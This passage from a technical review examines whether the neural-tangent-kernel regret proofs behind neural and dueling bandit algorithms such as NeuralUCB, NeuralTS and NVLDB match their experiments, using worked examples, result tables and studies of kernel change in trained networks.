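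But a diagonal matrix ignores how features vary together. Suppose λ = 1 and the learner has played an arm with features (1, 1)/√2, 98 times. With the full matrix, the squared uncertainty is 1/99 for this arm and 1 for an untried arm with features (1, −1)/√2. With the diagonal matrix, it is 1/50 for both, so the untried arm's bonus is about a seventh of what it should be.

The small penalties also loosen the proof's limit on how far the weights can move, which is 100 times as large at λ = 0.0001 as at λ = 1.

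### Exploration that the theorems do not set

None of the experiments on NeuralUCB and NeuralTS explores as much as the algorithm's theorem prescribes. For NeuralUCB with unit noise, the theoretical radius was about 14 in the favourable example with 20 feature directions and about 70 for contexts spread over a sphere in 20 dimensions. The largest γ Zhou and colleagues try is 10.

For NeuralTS on classification data, the gap follows from the reward norm S. Exactly one arm per round has reward 1, so the squared length of the reward vector is T. The largest eigenvalue of H is at most the trace of H, which is 1.5TK for the kernel with one hidden layer. S is therefore at least √(4/(3K)), which is 0.37 with ten classes and 0.82 with two. The theorem's ν is at least S even with noiseless rewards, but the largest ν in the experiments is 0.1.

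Zhou and colleagues run each algorithm with every setting in a grid and report the best one. A deployed learner can't do this, because it would have to repeat the same 10,000 rounds for each setting. Verma and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing ν = 1 from runs of the linear baselines instead of tuning their own algorithms. Their theorem would set ν to about 17 even with an effective dimension of 20 and rewards between −1 and 1.

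### Changes that move the dueling network away from the kernel

Two of the changes in the dueling experiments directly affect laziness. The theorem's penalty pulls the weights towards θ₀, whereas the code's penalty pulls them towards zero and is 25 times weaker with 50 hidden units and λ = 1. In a ReLU network with two hidden layers, halving every weight divides the gradient by 4 and the tangent kernel by 16, so strong shrinkage would change the kernel even if the network learned nothing else.

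The second change is that the network Verma and colleagues define omits the factor √m that multiplies NeuralUCB's output. In a network with one hidden layer and the same initial weights, this omission changes α(m) from order 1/√m, the lazy scaling, to order 1/m. If the code follows the printed definition, even a very wide network could learn features. The experiments use two hidden layers, so the result for one hidden layer is only a guide.

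The Square reward, 10(aᵀx)², also exceeds the limit of 1 that the dueling theorem assumes. Verma and colleagues draw the entries of a and x uniformly from −1 to 1, so the reward averages about 5.6 and can exceed 60 for a typical a. At a reward difference of 60, the factor 1/κ_μ in the regret bound is about 10²⁶. Two random arms differ by about 7 on average, and at a difference of 7 the better arm wins 99.9% of the time, so many duels have almost no noise. Their other test reward, cos(3aᵀx), stays within the theorem's limit.

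The difference between theory and practice is clearest in NVLDB's step size. The theorem's upper limit on the step size has T⁶ in the denominator. With five inputs, 500 hidden units and T = 10,000 rounds, the limit is about 4 × 10⁻³⁴. In double-precision arithmetic, 20 steps of that size would not change any nonzero hidden weight. The theorem therefore describes an output layer trained on nearly random hidden features, while the experiments train the hidden layers with a step size of 0.001.

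### Results on classification data

Zhang and colleagues give final regrets for eight methods, averaged over 20 runs according to their appendix or 8 according to the main text. The table below lists six of these methods, along with random choice. BootstrapNN trains ten networks on random subsets of the data and picks one at random in each round. The ε-greedy method uses a neural network and usually plays the arm with the highest predicted reward, but sometimes plays a random arm.

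| Method | Adult | Covertype | Magic | MNIST | Mushroom | Shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 9,000 | 4,062 | 8,571 |
| Linear UCB | 2,098 | 3,223 | 2,604 | 2,544 | 563 | 967 |
| Kernel UCB | 2,080 | 3,546 | 2,407 | 3,596 | 199 | 167 |
| BootstrapNN | 2,097 | 3,067 | 2,269 | 1,766 | 132 | 212 |
| ε-greedy | 2,329 | 3,334 | 2,382 | 1,893 | 323 | 682 |
| NeuralUCB | 2,062 | 3,012 | 2,033 | 2,072 | 160 | 339 |
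| NeuralTS | 2,093 | 2,999 | 2,037 | 1,583 | 115 | 232 |

NeuralTS has the lowest regret on three data sets and NeuralUCB on two. Their advantage over linear UCB is large on Mushroom and Shuttle and negligible on Adult. Kernel UCB has the lowest regret on Shuttle, even though Zhang and colleagues stop training the kernel methods after 1,000 rounds to save computation. Zhou and colleagues also stop adding data to their kernel baseline after 1,000 rounds, so neither paper shows how the networks compare with a kernel method that uses all the data.

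The ε-greedy row gives the best evidence about exploration because ε-greedy, like NeuralUCB, predicts rewards with a network. NeuralUCB's regret is lower than ε-greedy's by 10% to 15% on Adult, Covertype and Magic and by about 50% on Mushroom and Shuttle, but 9% higher on MNIST. The gradient-based bonus is therefore useful on most of these data sets, although no theorem covers it at this width. BootstrapNN also explores well without this bonus, and it beats NeuralUCB on three of the six data sets.

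NeuralUCB's regret also varies a lot between runs, at 2,072 ± 922 on MNIST and 339 ± 386 on Shuttle. Regret cannot be negative, so a spread larger than the mean, as on Shuttle, suggests that a few runs went very badly. NeuralTS varies less on both data sets, and it also loses less than NeuralUCB when rewards arrive in batches. Zhang and colleagues attribute this robustness to NeuralTS's random choices, which keep it exploring between updates.

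### Synthetic rewards and their baselines

The synthetic tests make it easy to outperform linear methods. All three of Zhou and colleagues' rewards and both dueling rewards have the same value at x and −x, and the contexts come from distributions with the same symmetry. The best linear prediction of the reward therefore has a slope of zero, so it is the same for every context. Zhou and colleagues report that LinUCB fails on nearly all tasks. Verma and colleagues compare their algorithms only with linear baselines.

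The three rewards in the NeuralUCB experiments are also more alike than they look. With 20 inputs, aᵀx usually has a magnitude of about 0.2, so cos(3aᵀx) is close to 1 − 4.5(aᵀx)². A quadratic function of aᵀx accounts for about 99% of the variance in the cosine reward. The synthetic tests therefore measure how well each method learns a quadratic in 20 dimensions, and provide little evidence about performance on more irregular rewards.

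Oh and colleagues also make a harder comparison, between NVLDB and the neural algorithms of Verma and colleagues. NVLDB has lower average regret on all three synthetic tasks, over 20 random seeds. It also trains more, taking 20 gradient steps in every round on a network with 100 hidden units. With the published settings, NDB-UCB has 50 units per layer and takes 50 steps every 20 rounds, one eighth as many per round. Oh and colleagues ran the official code unmodified, so NVLDB's advantage may come from the extra training as well as the different exploration method.

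They also test whether weighting comparisons by their variance helps. On the Statlog data, with preferences that contain no randomness, one version of NVLDB has a cumulative average regret of 0.017 after 200 rounds, compared with 0.199 without the weights. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because it requires the slope of the link function to stay above a positive constant, and outcomes that are certain would need infinitely large reward differences.

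### Does training the features help?

The comparison most relevant to the theory is between NeuralUCB and NeuralUCB₀, which runs ridge regression on the gradients at initialisation. NeuralUCB had lower regret, and Zhou and colleagues conclude from this that a trained network predicts rewards better than a fixed feature map from the tangent kernel.

If training were lazy and ran to convergence, the trained network would make nearly the same predictions as ridge regression on its initial gradients, and with equal exploration the two algorithms would have nearly equal regret. A real advantage for NeuralUCB is therefore evidence that the network has left the regime in which the proof explains its behaviour.

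Feature learning is a plausible cause, because two of the synthetic rewards depend on a single direction a. A fixed kernel has to learn a coefficient for each of the 209 quadratic components in 20 dimensions. A network that aligns its hidden units with a has far less to learn, because a has only 20 entries.

Several differences between the two algorithms could also explain the result, however.

One is the amount of exploration. The smallest multiplier in NeuralUCB's grid is 0.01. NeuralUCB₀'s grid instead varies ν, λ, δ and S, which suggests that the algorithm computes its multiplier from the usual confidence formula. If so, even the smallest ν, 0.1, gives a multiplier of about 1 to 4 by the last round when λ = 1, depending on how many directions the features span. If low exploration works best on these problems, only NeuralUCB could be tuned to use it. NeuralUCB₀ has the larger grid, with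 108 settings against 12, but most of the extra settings only change the multiplier within the higher range.

Width also matters, because with 20 hidden units the initial gradients are a crude random sample of the infinite-width kernel. Consider an idealised case with Gaussian inputs and 20 hidden units whose initial weights point along the 20 coordinate axes. For a typical direction a, the best linear combination of the initial gradient features captures at most about 79% of the variance of (aᵀx)². Two hidden units that training has turned to a and −a capture 88%, and the other 18 can improve the fit. So NeuralUCB₀ fails at this width partly because of its random features, and a wider version might do much better.

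On the real data, the diagonal approximation may have put NeuralUCB₀ at a further disadvantage. NeuralUCB uses the matrix only for its bonus and makes its predictions with a network trained by gradient descent, whereas NeuralUCB₀ uses ridge regression, which also requires the matrix for predictions. In the example with two features and 98 plays, if every play returned a reward of 1, ridge regression would predict 0.99 for that arm with the full matrix and 1.96 with the diagonal one. If Zhou and colleagues' code uses the diagonal matrix for both the bonus and the predictions, as their description suggests, then part of NeuralUCB's advantage comes from the approximation's error in NeuralUCB₀'s predictions, not from learned features.

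Another comparison in the same paper avoids the exploration problem. Neural ε-greedy and Neural ε-greedy₀ differ in the same way as the two UCB algorithms, but both explore at random with the same four values of ε. The trained version again has lower regret. On the synthetic rewards, where the matrix is full, the main remaining explanations besides feature learning are the small width and the training method. Stopping stochastic gradient descent early regularises a model differently from ridge regression, which could change regret even if the features stayed fixed.

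On balance, the results suggest that training improves predictions at these widths. They do not show how much of the improvement comes from changes in the network's features, or whether it would persist in a network wide enough for the theorem to apply.

### Neural bandits and language models

The wording of a prompt can change a language model's accuracy considerably, and testing many prompts is expensive. A bandit algorithm can treat each candidate prompt as an arm. Wang and colleagues do this for 29 tasks, including sentiment analysis, reasoning and translation. Each task has 500 candidate prompts, and a prompt's reward is the model's accuracy on 50 held-out examples.

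The bandit's network takes a vector that represents the prompt and predicts a reward. The paper defines the trainable parameters as only the weight matrices of this fully connected network, so the model that produces the prompt vectors stays frozen. The theorem allows this because it accepts any fixed input vectors. A good embedding may place prompts of similar quality close together, which can lower the reward norm S. However, because the language model's features are part of the fixed input, the experiment doesn't test a bandit that changes them.

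The other conditions still apply. The same 500 prompts recur in every round, so λ₀ has to be defined on the distinct prompts, and it can still be very small if two prompts have nearly the same wording. In the worst case for a pool of this size, the effective dimension is 500, and a bound of d̃√T falls below T only after 250,000 comparisons, even ignoring logarithms and the factor 1/κ_μ.

These experiments also don't show that a network is necessary. Wang and colleagues compare their linear algorithm with other linear ones and their neural algorithm with other neural ones. If the reward is already close to linear in the prompt vectors, the linear method might be enough.

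The set-up comes from *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback*, a 2024 paper by Lin and colleagues. An earlier method, INSTINCT (2023), combines a neural bandit with a transformer to choose instructions. There too, the theorem could apply only if the transformer's weights stay fixed while the bandit runs. Verma and colleagues leave experiments on aligning language models to future work.

*Contextual Rollout Bandits for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs a bandit while training a language model on mathematical problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers, or rollouts, to each problem, and a small separate network selects which of them to train on. The network's input is ten statistics about each rollout, such as its reward, its length and how often training has used it, but not the text itself. The network takes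 one gradient step per round and explores with ε-greedy, choosing either the highest-scoring rollout or the newest.

Lu and colleagues report better accuracy and training efficiency on six mathematics benchmarks with three reinforcement learning methods. They also prove a sublinear regret bound for a simplified setting in which the bandit selects one rollout at a time. The NeuralUCB theorem does not cover the full system because it assumes a fixed reward function, and the value of a rollout changes as the language model improves. The theorem could apply only if the ten statistics captured everything relevant about the model's current state.

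The rewards are also small compared with the regret bound. The bandit's reward is the change in the language model's average score from one round to the next, with an adjustment for entropy. Without that adjustment, the rewards add up to the total improvement over training. If the average score rises by 0.3 over 1,000 rounds, the average improvement is 0.0003 per round. A regret bound of √T, with a constant of 1, would allow an average loss of about 0.03 per round, or about 100 times that improvement. The evidence that this method works comes from the benchmarks.

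### Regret curves and the √T rate

The papers often cite a flattening regret curve as support for their theorems. Oh and colleagues, for example, report that average regret per round keeps falling through 10,000 rounds. With 500 hidden units and the Square reward, one version of NVLDB reaches 0.39 ± 0.04 per round.

A falling average is weak evidence for a √T rate, because any learner that pays a high cost early on will show one. Here are two curves that pass through 0.39 at 10,000 rounds:

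| Rounds | Average regret if R_T = 39√T | Average regret if R_T = 1,000 + 0.29T |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 1.29 |
| 10,000 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 100,000 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The second learner never reliably finds the best arm, and its regret grows linearly. The two averages differ by only 5% at 1,000 rounds and agree at 10,000. Telling the two curves apart requires longer runs or a careful fit to the whole curve.

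Another complication is that the experiments on classification data count every mistake as regret. If two people in the Adult data have the same recorded features but different labels, no classifier can be right about both, so the number of mistakes grows linearly even for the best possible learner. The theorems define regret relative to the arm with the highest expected reward, but the data sets do not contain the probabilities needed to calculate this regret.

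To test the proof's explanation of regret, which relies on lazy training, an experiment has to measure something that lazy training predicts, such as how much the gradients change during training or whether a linearised copy of the network makes the same choices. Even a clear √T regret curve would not confirm the explanation, because BootstrapNN, which these theorems don't cover, could produce the same curve.

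## Controlled tests of whether practical networks behave like their kernel

Several experiments directly test different parts of the linear approximation: that the weights barely move during training, that the kernel barely changes, and that the confidence intervals contain the true rewards. Measurements on large image classifiers contradict the claims about weights and kernels. There is less evidence about the small, fully connected networks in bandit papers, and very little about whether their confidence intervals are valid.

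### How the three claims come apart

In the regret proofs, small weight movement keeps the gradients stable, and stable gradients make the network a linear model, which has valid intervals. A stable kernel also limits weight movement. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) used the proof assistant Lean to check an argument for this in a two-layer network with a smooth activation, trained on squared loss. In that argument, a stable kernel makes the training error fall exponentially, which keeps the weights from moving far enough to destabilize the kernel.

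Zhu's conditions also require a much larger width to keep the kernel stable during training than to bring it close enough to its infinite-width limit at initialisation. With 16 training inputs in eight dimensions, a width of about 200 million is enough at initialisation, but stability throughout training requires at least 2.5 × 10¹⁵, about ten million times larger. A good match before training is therefore weak evidence that the kernel will stay the same.

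Outside the conditions of these proofs, the kernel can change even when the weights barely move. Consider a hidden layer with a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix W whose entries have variance 1/1,000. As a vector, W has length about 32, and it maps a unit vector v to a vector of length about 1. If training adds 2uvᵀ, where u is another unit vector, the weights move by only 6% of their initial length. But the layer's output for v becomes Wv + 2u, with length about 2.2. The gradients of the next layer depend on this output, so the kernel changes substantially for inputs whose representation entering this layer is close to v.

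If training updates only the output layer, the network is exactly linear in the trained weights, so the kernel for those weights stays constant however far they move.

Whether confidence intervals cover the true reward needs to be tested separately from whether the network behaves like its kernel. A linear bandit has an exactly constant kernel, but its intervals can miss the true reward if the user sets the reward norm S or the noise level too low. Conversely, an interval from −1,000 to 1,000 covers every reward between 0 and 1, whatever the network has learned.

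### Kernel change during training

Chizat and colleagues varied how lazy a network is by scaling its output. They multiplied the output by α, divided the loss by α² and subtracted the initial output. As they raised α from 1 to 10⁷ for VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell and then levelled off. They also measured kernel change indirectly, using the share of ReLU units that responded to the same inputs before and after training. In a widened ResNet-18 at α = 10⁷, this share was 100% and test accuracy was 56.7%, compared with 91.0% accuracy after ordinary training.

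This design depends on the optimiser. With plain gradient descent, weight updates shrink as α grows. Adam divides each gradient by its recent average size, which cancels most of this effect, so the weights can still move a long way. *Unintended Effects on Adaptive Learning Rate for Training Neural Network* (2021) warns that combining output scaling with an adaptive optimiser can lead researchers to misinterpret such experiments. Adding output scaling to a bandit trained with Adam, such as NVLDB, would create the same problem.

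Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured the kernel directly. They computed the kernel matrix K on a set of examples at different points in training and compared two such matrices by

1 − ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖)

where ⟨K, K′⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The result is 0 if the matrices differ only in scale. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the kernel changed rapidly in the first two to three epochs (passes over the training data) and then kept changing at a steady rate.

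To test whether the change in the kernel was useful, Fort and colleagues trained the network normally up to some epoch, linearised it there and continued training the linear model. After fewer than four epochs, the new kernel outperformed the initial one by a factor of three. After 15% to 45% of training, it matched the fully trained network. A linear model can therefore describe the later part of training well, but its features are learned from the data. The bandit proofs require the gradients at θ₀ instead.

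This distance does not measure growth in the kernel's overall scale, which affects a bandit's exploration. In the network a·b·x, the kernel coefficient grew from 1 to 8.06, but the distance is zero because the kernel's shape cannot change with only one input. The exploration bonus of an untried arm would still grow by a factor of √8.06, or about 2.8. *Mathematical Foundations of Neural Tangents and Infinite-Width Networks* (2025) uses the norm of the difference between the current and initial kernels, which also captures this growth. A bandit experiment should report both the distance and this norm.

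### Finite and infinite networks

Image classifiers may be a poor guide to bandit networks, which are usually small and fully connected. According to earlier work reviewed in *Unintended Effects on Adaptive Learning Rate for Training Neural Network*, lazy training often outperforms ordinary training in fully connected networks, and NTK methods outperform standard networks on data sets from the UCI repository, a common source of bandit benchmarks. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) cites a similar result for infinitely wide networks. These comparisons show that a kernel can predict well, but not that a trained network behaves like that kernel. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022) found in *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* that whether a fully connected network does so depends on its depth and the settings of its random initialisation.

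*Empirical Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Learning* describes realistic settings in which a finite network's error falls with a steeper power of the number of examples than its initial kernel's error does. Because a bandit's data set grows every round, a kernel that matches the network early in a run may be less accurate than the network later.

Recent work still reports differences between practical networks and their kernels. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (Liu, Tai and colleagues, 2025) compared the prediction errors of trained networks with those of kernel regression. Adding a layer to the network and updating the kernel to match changed the network's errors differently from the kernel's. A kernel that does not account for training gave nearly the same errors as the NTK. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*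 (2026) still describes practical networks as often operating far from the lazy limit.

### Cross-entropy and endless training

The dueling algorithms train on cross-entropy, which can change the kernel at any finite width if training never stops. Squared loss has finite target outputs, but cross-entropy with labels of 0 and 1 keeps pushing the outputs towards plus or minus infinity, so the weights have to grow without limit. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025) prove in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* that at some time during training on n examples, the kernel differs from the NTK by at least λ₀/(2n²), whatever the width.

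That guaranteed difference is only 0.00005 for n = 100 and λ₀ = 1, but the changes in Yu and colleagues' experiments are easy to see. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 2,000 units for 10,000 epochs on six points around a circle, with alternating labels. Wide networks had stable kernels at initialisation, but the kernel moved far from its starting values during training.

The result is consistent with the dueling theorems, because their loss penalises distance from θ₀, which keeps the weights within a fixed distance of it. The result also shows how much the proof relies on this penalty, because the proof assumes that training reaches a point where the gradient is zero. Without the penalty, the loss might have no such finite point if every duel had a consistent outcome.

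Short training also limits how far the output diverges. With a single training example and a constant kernel value of 1, the output grows roughly like the logarithm of training time, reaching only about 9 at time 10,000. Verma and colleagues take 50 gradient steps per retraining, so the divergence probably matters little in their runs.

### Stability and weight movement in wide networks

In the preprint *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) test whether kernel theory makes useful predictions for networks of practical width in optimisation, continual learning and bandits.

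The optimisation test concerns natural gradient descent, which adjusts each step for the curvature of the problem. It has a guarantee of fast convergence if the Jacobian J, the matrix of the network's gradients on all training examples, is stable near its initial value J₀. At every point within a distance ρ of the initial weights, the condition is

‖J − J₀‖ ≤ √λ_min / 6

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel matrix and ρ is three times the initial error divided by √λ_min. Wenger and colleagues drew random weights at distance ρ and calculated the change in J.

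The change exceeded the limit in every network tested. A two-layer ReLU network with 16 training examples still exceeded it at a width of 10 million. Fully connected networks with three and five layers came closer at around 500 units but stayed well above it. For a WideResNet, a convolutional network with extra channels, trained on 400 CIFAR-10 images, the change was many orders of magnitude too large, and more data widened the gap.

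The two-layer network's failure is compatible with the theory, whose theorem requires a width of order N⁴/(λ₀⁴δ³) for N examples. This is about 5 × 10⁸ with N = 16, δ = 0.05, a generous λ₀ = 1 and a constant of 1. The condition is also strict, allowing J to change by only 0.17% of its size if the largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is 10,000 times the smallest. Because the test uses random weights, it does not measure how much the kernel changes during training.

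In the continual learning test, Wenger and colleagues trained networks on a series of tasks and measured ‖θ_T − θ₀‖/‖θ₀‖, the distance between the initial and final weights relative to the norm of the initial weights. For a two-layer network on rotated MNIST digits, increasing the width brought this relative distance toward zero and reduced forgetting of earlier tasks, as lazy training predicts.

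In WideResNets trained to high accuracy on sequences of image tasks, by contrast, the weights moved a long way even at widths beyond those used in practice, and forgetting did not decrease with width. With only five epochs per task, wider networks did forget less, but mainly because they had learned less. The experiments differed in step size as well as depth, with the two-layer network using a step size 1,000 times smaller.

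### The bandit test

The bandit experiment tests the exploration multiplier γ_t that the NeuralUCB theorem prescribes. Wenger and colleagues used six UCI classification data sets with 2 to 26 classes. Their network had two hidden layers of 100 units, and they retrained it every 100 rounds with AdamW. They calculated uncertainty from the trained network's gradients, using an approximation to the full matrix.

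They then compared several ways of setting the multiplier:

- a constant of 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10
- the theoretical γ_t, for widths of 100 and 1,024
- a multiplier of 1, with the scale of the uncertainty estimated from the data by marginal likelihood, which picks the scale that makes the observed rewards most probable
- random choice of arms, as a baseline.

The theoretical γ_t had higher regret than everything except random choice, and often did no better than random. The best constant was 0.01, and the marginal-likelihood versions came close to its total regret without a search over constants.

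The theoretical multiplier fails because it includes the proof's allowance for linearisation error, which is very large at these widths. Its largest term is of order m^(−1/6)t^(19/6), or about 1.5 billion at round 1,000 with m = 100 if the unstated constants are 1. Correcting the algebra in the proof lowers the exponent of t to 13/6 and the term to about 1.5 million. Increasing the width to 1,024 reduces either value by only a third, which explains why Wenger and colleagues saw no discernible benefit from the wider network.

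With a multiplier this large, the predictions no longer affect the choice of arm. Suppose arm A has a predicted reward of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.10, and arm B has a predicted reward of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.11:

| Multiplier | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.21 | A |
| 80 | 8.9 | 8.9 | Tie |
| 1,000 | 100.9 | 110.1 | B |

Above 80, the learner picks B only because B is slightly more uncertain. After playing B a few times, it switches to whichever arm is then most uncertain. In a classification problem with K classes, its choices are right about one time in K, the same as random guessing.

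More data does not correct this, because an arm's uncertainty shrinks no faster than 1/√t when the gradient features have bounded length. Even with the corrected exponent, the bonus therefore grows at least as fast as t^(5/3).

The test is limited because the theorem's constants are unspecified and the paper does not list the values behind its curves. The training method also differs from the theorem's, although the same over-exploration appeared on one data set under the NTK parametrisation. More importantly, a huge γ_t reflects a loose upper bound on the linearisation error, and the actual error may be much smaller. The result shows that the theorem's prescription is useless at these widths, but it does not measure how far the network was from its kernel. The intervals were so wide that they may even have covered the true values almost always.

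| Measurement | Weight movement | Kernel change | Interval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from initial weights (Wenger and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
| Jacobian at random nearby weights (Wenger and colleagues) | No | Near θ₀, not along the training path | No |
| Unchanged ReLU activations (Chizat and colleagues) | No | Indirectly | No |
| Kernel distance between epochs (Fort and colleagues) | No | Shape, not size | No |
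| Errors of network and kernel regression (Liu and colleagues) | No | Indirectly | No |
| Regret with theoretical γ_t (Wenger and colleagues) | No | No | No |
| Share of intervals containing the true reward | No | No | Yes |

### Missing measurements in dueling runs

No published study appears to track weight movement, kernel change or interval coverage during a dueling bandit run. Verma and colleagues prove a limit on weight movement, but it does not apply to their experiments because their code changes the penalty. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025) makes the same change.

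These measurements would take little compute for networks with 50 hidden units. At each retraining, researchers could record the distance from θ₀ and compare the current kernel with the initial one on a fixed set of pairs. The comparison should use differences between the two arms' gradients, because the dueling bonus depends only on those differences. If training added the same vector to every arm's gradient, it would change the kernel for single arms without changing the differences.

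Researchers could also test whether changes in the kernel during training affect decisions. *Federated Neural Bandits* (2022) calculates its bonuses from gradients at θ₀, while NeuralUCB and NeuralTS use gradients at the trained weights. Calculating both bonuses in the same dueling run would show how often they lead to different choices.

Measuring coverage requires known rewards, which synthetic problems provide. *On Uncertainty Quantification for Near-Bayes Optimal Algorithms* (2024) reports such a test for a method that does not use the NTK. On eight test problems, the method's nominal 90% intervals contained the truth between 70% and 96% of the time. The dueling theorem's guarantee is much stronger than average coverage. With five arms, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, all 100,000 intervals must hold simultaneously in 95% of runs. Intervals with 95% average coverage would fail about 5,000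 times in a single run.

### Small tuned bonuses

Supporters of neural bandits can reply that nobody uses the theoretical γ_t and that a small constant works well. Wenger and colleagues' results support this, since γ = 0.01 performed best. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, also report state-of-the-art uncertainty estimates from networks linearised at the end of training. A trained network's gradients therefore seem useful for identifying which predictions are uncertain.

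The regret proof bounds the loss in each round by the width of a confidence interval, so the interval must be valid, not just a useful guide. Suppose an arm gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. After n plays, the error in its estimated reward has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n, while γ = 0.01 gives an interval of about ±0.01/√n. This interval contains the true reward about 1.6% of the time.

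A small constant can also lead to linear regret. Suppose two arms with unrelated features give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, λ = 1, and both estimates start at zero. If the learner tries the worse arm first and receives a reward, that arm's estimate rises to 0.5. The better arm's score is still only 0.01, so the learner almost certainly never tries it and loses an average of 0.1 per round. This happens in about a quarter of runs, so expected regret grows in proportion to T.

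The UCI benchmarks probably avoid this problem because the inputs change every round. A nearly greedy network ranks the arms differently for different inputs, so it tries all of them even with a small exploration bonus. The success of γ = 0.01 is evidence that the heuristic suits such tasks, but the proof does not account for that success because its confidence intervals are almost certainly invalid at that setting.

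## Which proof steps fail when the network learns features

A tuned constant such as γ = 0.01 invalidates the confidence intervals by making them too narrow. Feature learning can invalidate them even when the exploration multiplier comes from the theory. When training moves the gradient features g(x;θ_t) far from g(x;θ₀), some steps of the regret proofs still hold, but a gradient change of less than 1% is enough to break others.

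*Online Limited Memory Neural-Linear Bandits with Likelihood Matching* (2021) tracked the tangent kernel for two fixed contexts while training networks with widths from 50 to 1,024 on the Shuttle bandit data. The kernel changed during a significant part of training, though it changed less in wider networks.

### The reward stays linear, but the network stops estimating it

The true linear parameter θ* depends only on the initial gradients and the true rewards, so nothing that happens in training can affect it. (It may not exist at small widths, however. The network in Zhou and colleagues' synthetic experiments has 420 parameters, so the gradients of 40,000 contexts cannot be linearly independent.)

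The proofs also have to show that the trained network estimates θ*. Zhou and colleagues run gradient descent on the network and on its linearised copy side by side. At each step, the penalty shrinks the gap between the two by a factor of 1 − ηmλ, while the change in the gradients adds a new error. The gap therefore levels off at the error per step divided by ηmλ, and the proof needs it to stay below √(t/(mλ)). If the gradients have changed by a fraction c of their length, this requires roughly

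2c√(tL/λ) ≤ 1

with the unstated constants set to 1. For t = 10,000, L = 2 and λ = 1, c can be at most 0.35%. The toy network 100·a·b·x, which was lazy by every measure above, changes its gradient by about 4%.

Beyond this limit, training may still fit the data well, and the penalty still bounds the distance from θ₀ provided that training does not increase the loss. But the proof no longer determines where the trained network lies within that distance, so it gives no error bound for untried arms.

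### One matrix, several networks

In round s, NeuralUCB adds the gradient g(x_s;θ_{s−1}) to its matrix Z. After several retrainings, Z contains gradients from several networks. The proof compares Z with Z̄, which is built from gradients evaluated at θ₀, and multiplies the confidence radius by √(1 + ‖Z − Z̄‖/λ) to cover the difference. If each gradient changes by 10%, this factor can reach about 63 in the example above.

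Replacing the network's predictions with ridge regression on the changing gradients would not solve the problem. Let φ_s = g(x_s;θ_{s−1})/√m be the feature vector in round s, φ_s⁰ its value at initialisation and w* = √m(θ* − θ₀). The vector w* gives the right reward with the initial features, but with the changed features its prediction is off by b_s = ⟨φ_s⁰ − φ_s, w*⟩. This error adds √(Σ_s b_s²) to the confidence radius. If the error is b in every round, the addition to the radius is b√t, which adds a term linear in T, 2bT√(2 log(det Z_T / det λI)), to the regret bound. Even with a log-determinant of 152, as in the favourable example with 20 directions, this term exceeds T when b is above 0.03.

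Other analyses contain similar terms. The radius in *Action-Centered Causal Bandits for Budget-Constrained Promotion Targeting* (2026) includes 2ε√t, where ε is an error tolerance for the initial features. That paper avoids comparing different networks by evaluating all gradients at initialisation, but it must separately assume that the resulting interval carries over to the trained network. Oh and colleagues add a bias term for representation learning to their confidence bound. *Contextual Bandit Optimization with Pre-Trained Neural Networks* (2025) gives a fallback bound from lazy training of order ε₀√d·KT + (KT)^(4/5), where ε₀ measures misspecification. With K = 4, T = 10,000 and d = 20, the first term alone exceeds T when ε₀ is above 0.056, ignoring constants.

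*Deep Neural Linear Bandits* (2019) proposes a fix for algorithms that explore with the last layer. After each retraining, the algorithm computes a new matrix for the new features so that the reward estimates for stored contexts keep the same mean and variance. The old concentration bounds still apply if the match is exact and the reward is linear in both the old and the new features. When the network learns features, the reward may not be linear in both, and a match on stored contexts may not hold for new ones.

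### An interval that misses the prediction

A network with two trainable parameters shows how the intervals fail. It has one hidden unit with a fixed bias of 1 and no activation function:

f(x) = b(1 + ax), starting at a = 0 and b = 0

Its gradient in (a, b) is (bx, 1 + ax), which is initially (0, 1) for every x. Suppose the true reward is 4 for every arm. The reward is then linear in the initial gradients, with θ* = (0, 4). The learner plays the arm x = 1 a hundred times and receives an average reward of 4.

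Ridge regression on the initial gradients estimates the reward as 3.96 ± 0.72 (with λ = 1, unit noise, δ = 0.05 and S = 4). All arms have the same initial gradient, so they share the interval from 3.24 to 4.68, which contains the true reward.

Training the network itself with the same penalty gives a = 1.30 and b = 1.73. The network predicts 3.99 for x = 1, which is nearly right, but only 1.73 for x = 0, far outside the interval. Training has made the prediction depend on x, although the data contain no information about how the reward depends on x.

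NeuralUCB centres its interval on the network's prediction, so the result for x = 0 depends on which gradients are in the matrix:

| Gradients in the matrix | Interval for x = 0 | Contains the true reward of 4? |
|---|---|---|
| All at initialisation | 1.73 ± 0.72 | No |
| 50 at initialisation, 50 after retraining | 1.73 ± 1.08 | No |
| All recomputed after training | 1.73 ± 4.55 | Yes |

The middle row shows what NeuralUCB would produce if it retrained every 50 rounds. Its matrix counts the first 50 plays of x = 1 as information about x = 0, because the two arms had the same gradient during those plays. After training, their gradients are 37° apart.

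The error can persist. Suppose later rounds offer x = 0 and a safe option known to be worth 3. In the first two rows, the highest plausible value for x = 0 is below 3, so the learner takes the safe option in every round, losing 1 each time, and never observes the reward at x = 0 that would correct its prediction.

Recomputing the gradients works here, and Verma and colleagues do it in their experiments. But no theorem covers this, because the recomputed gradients depend on the same noisy rewards whose influence the confidence radius is supposed to bound.

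### The sum of the bonuses

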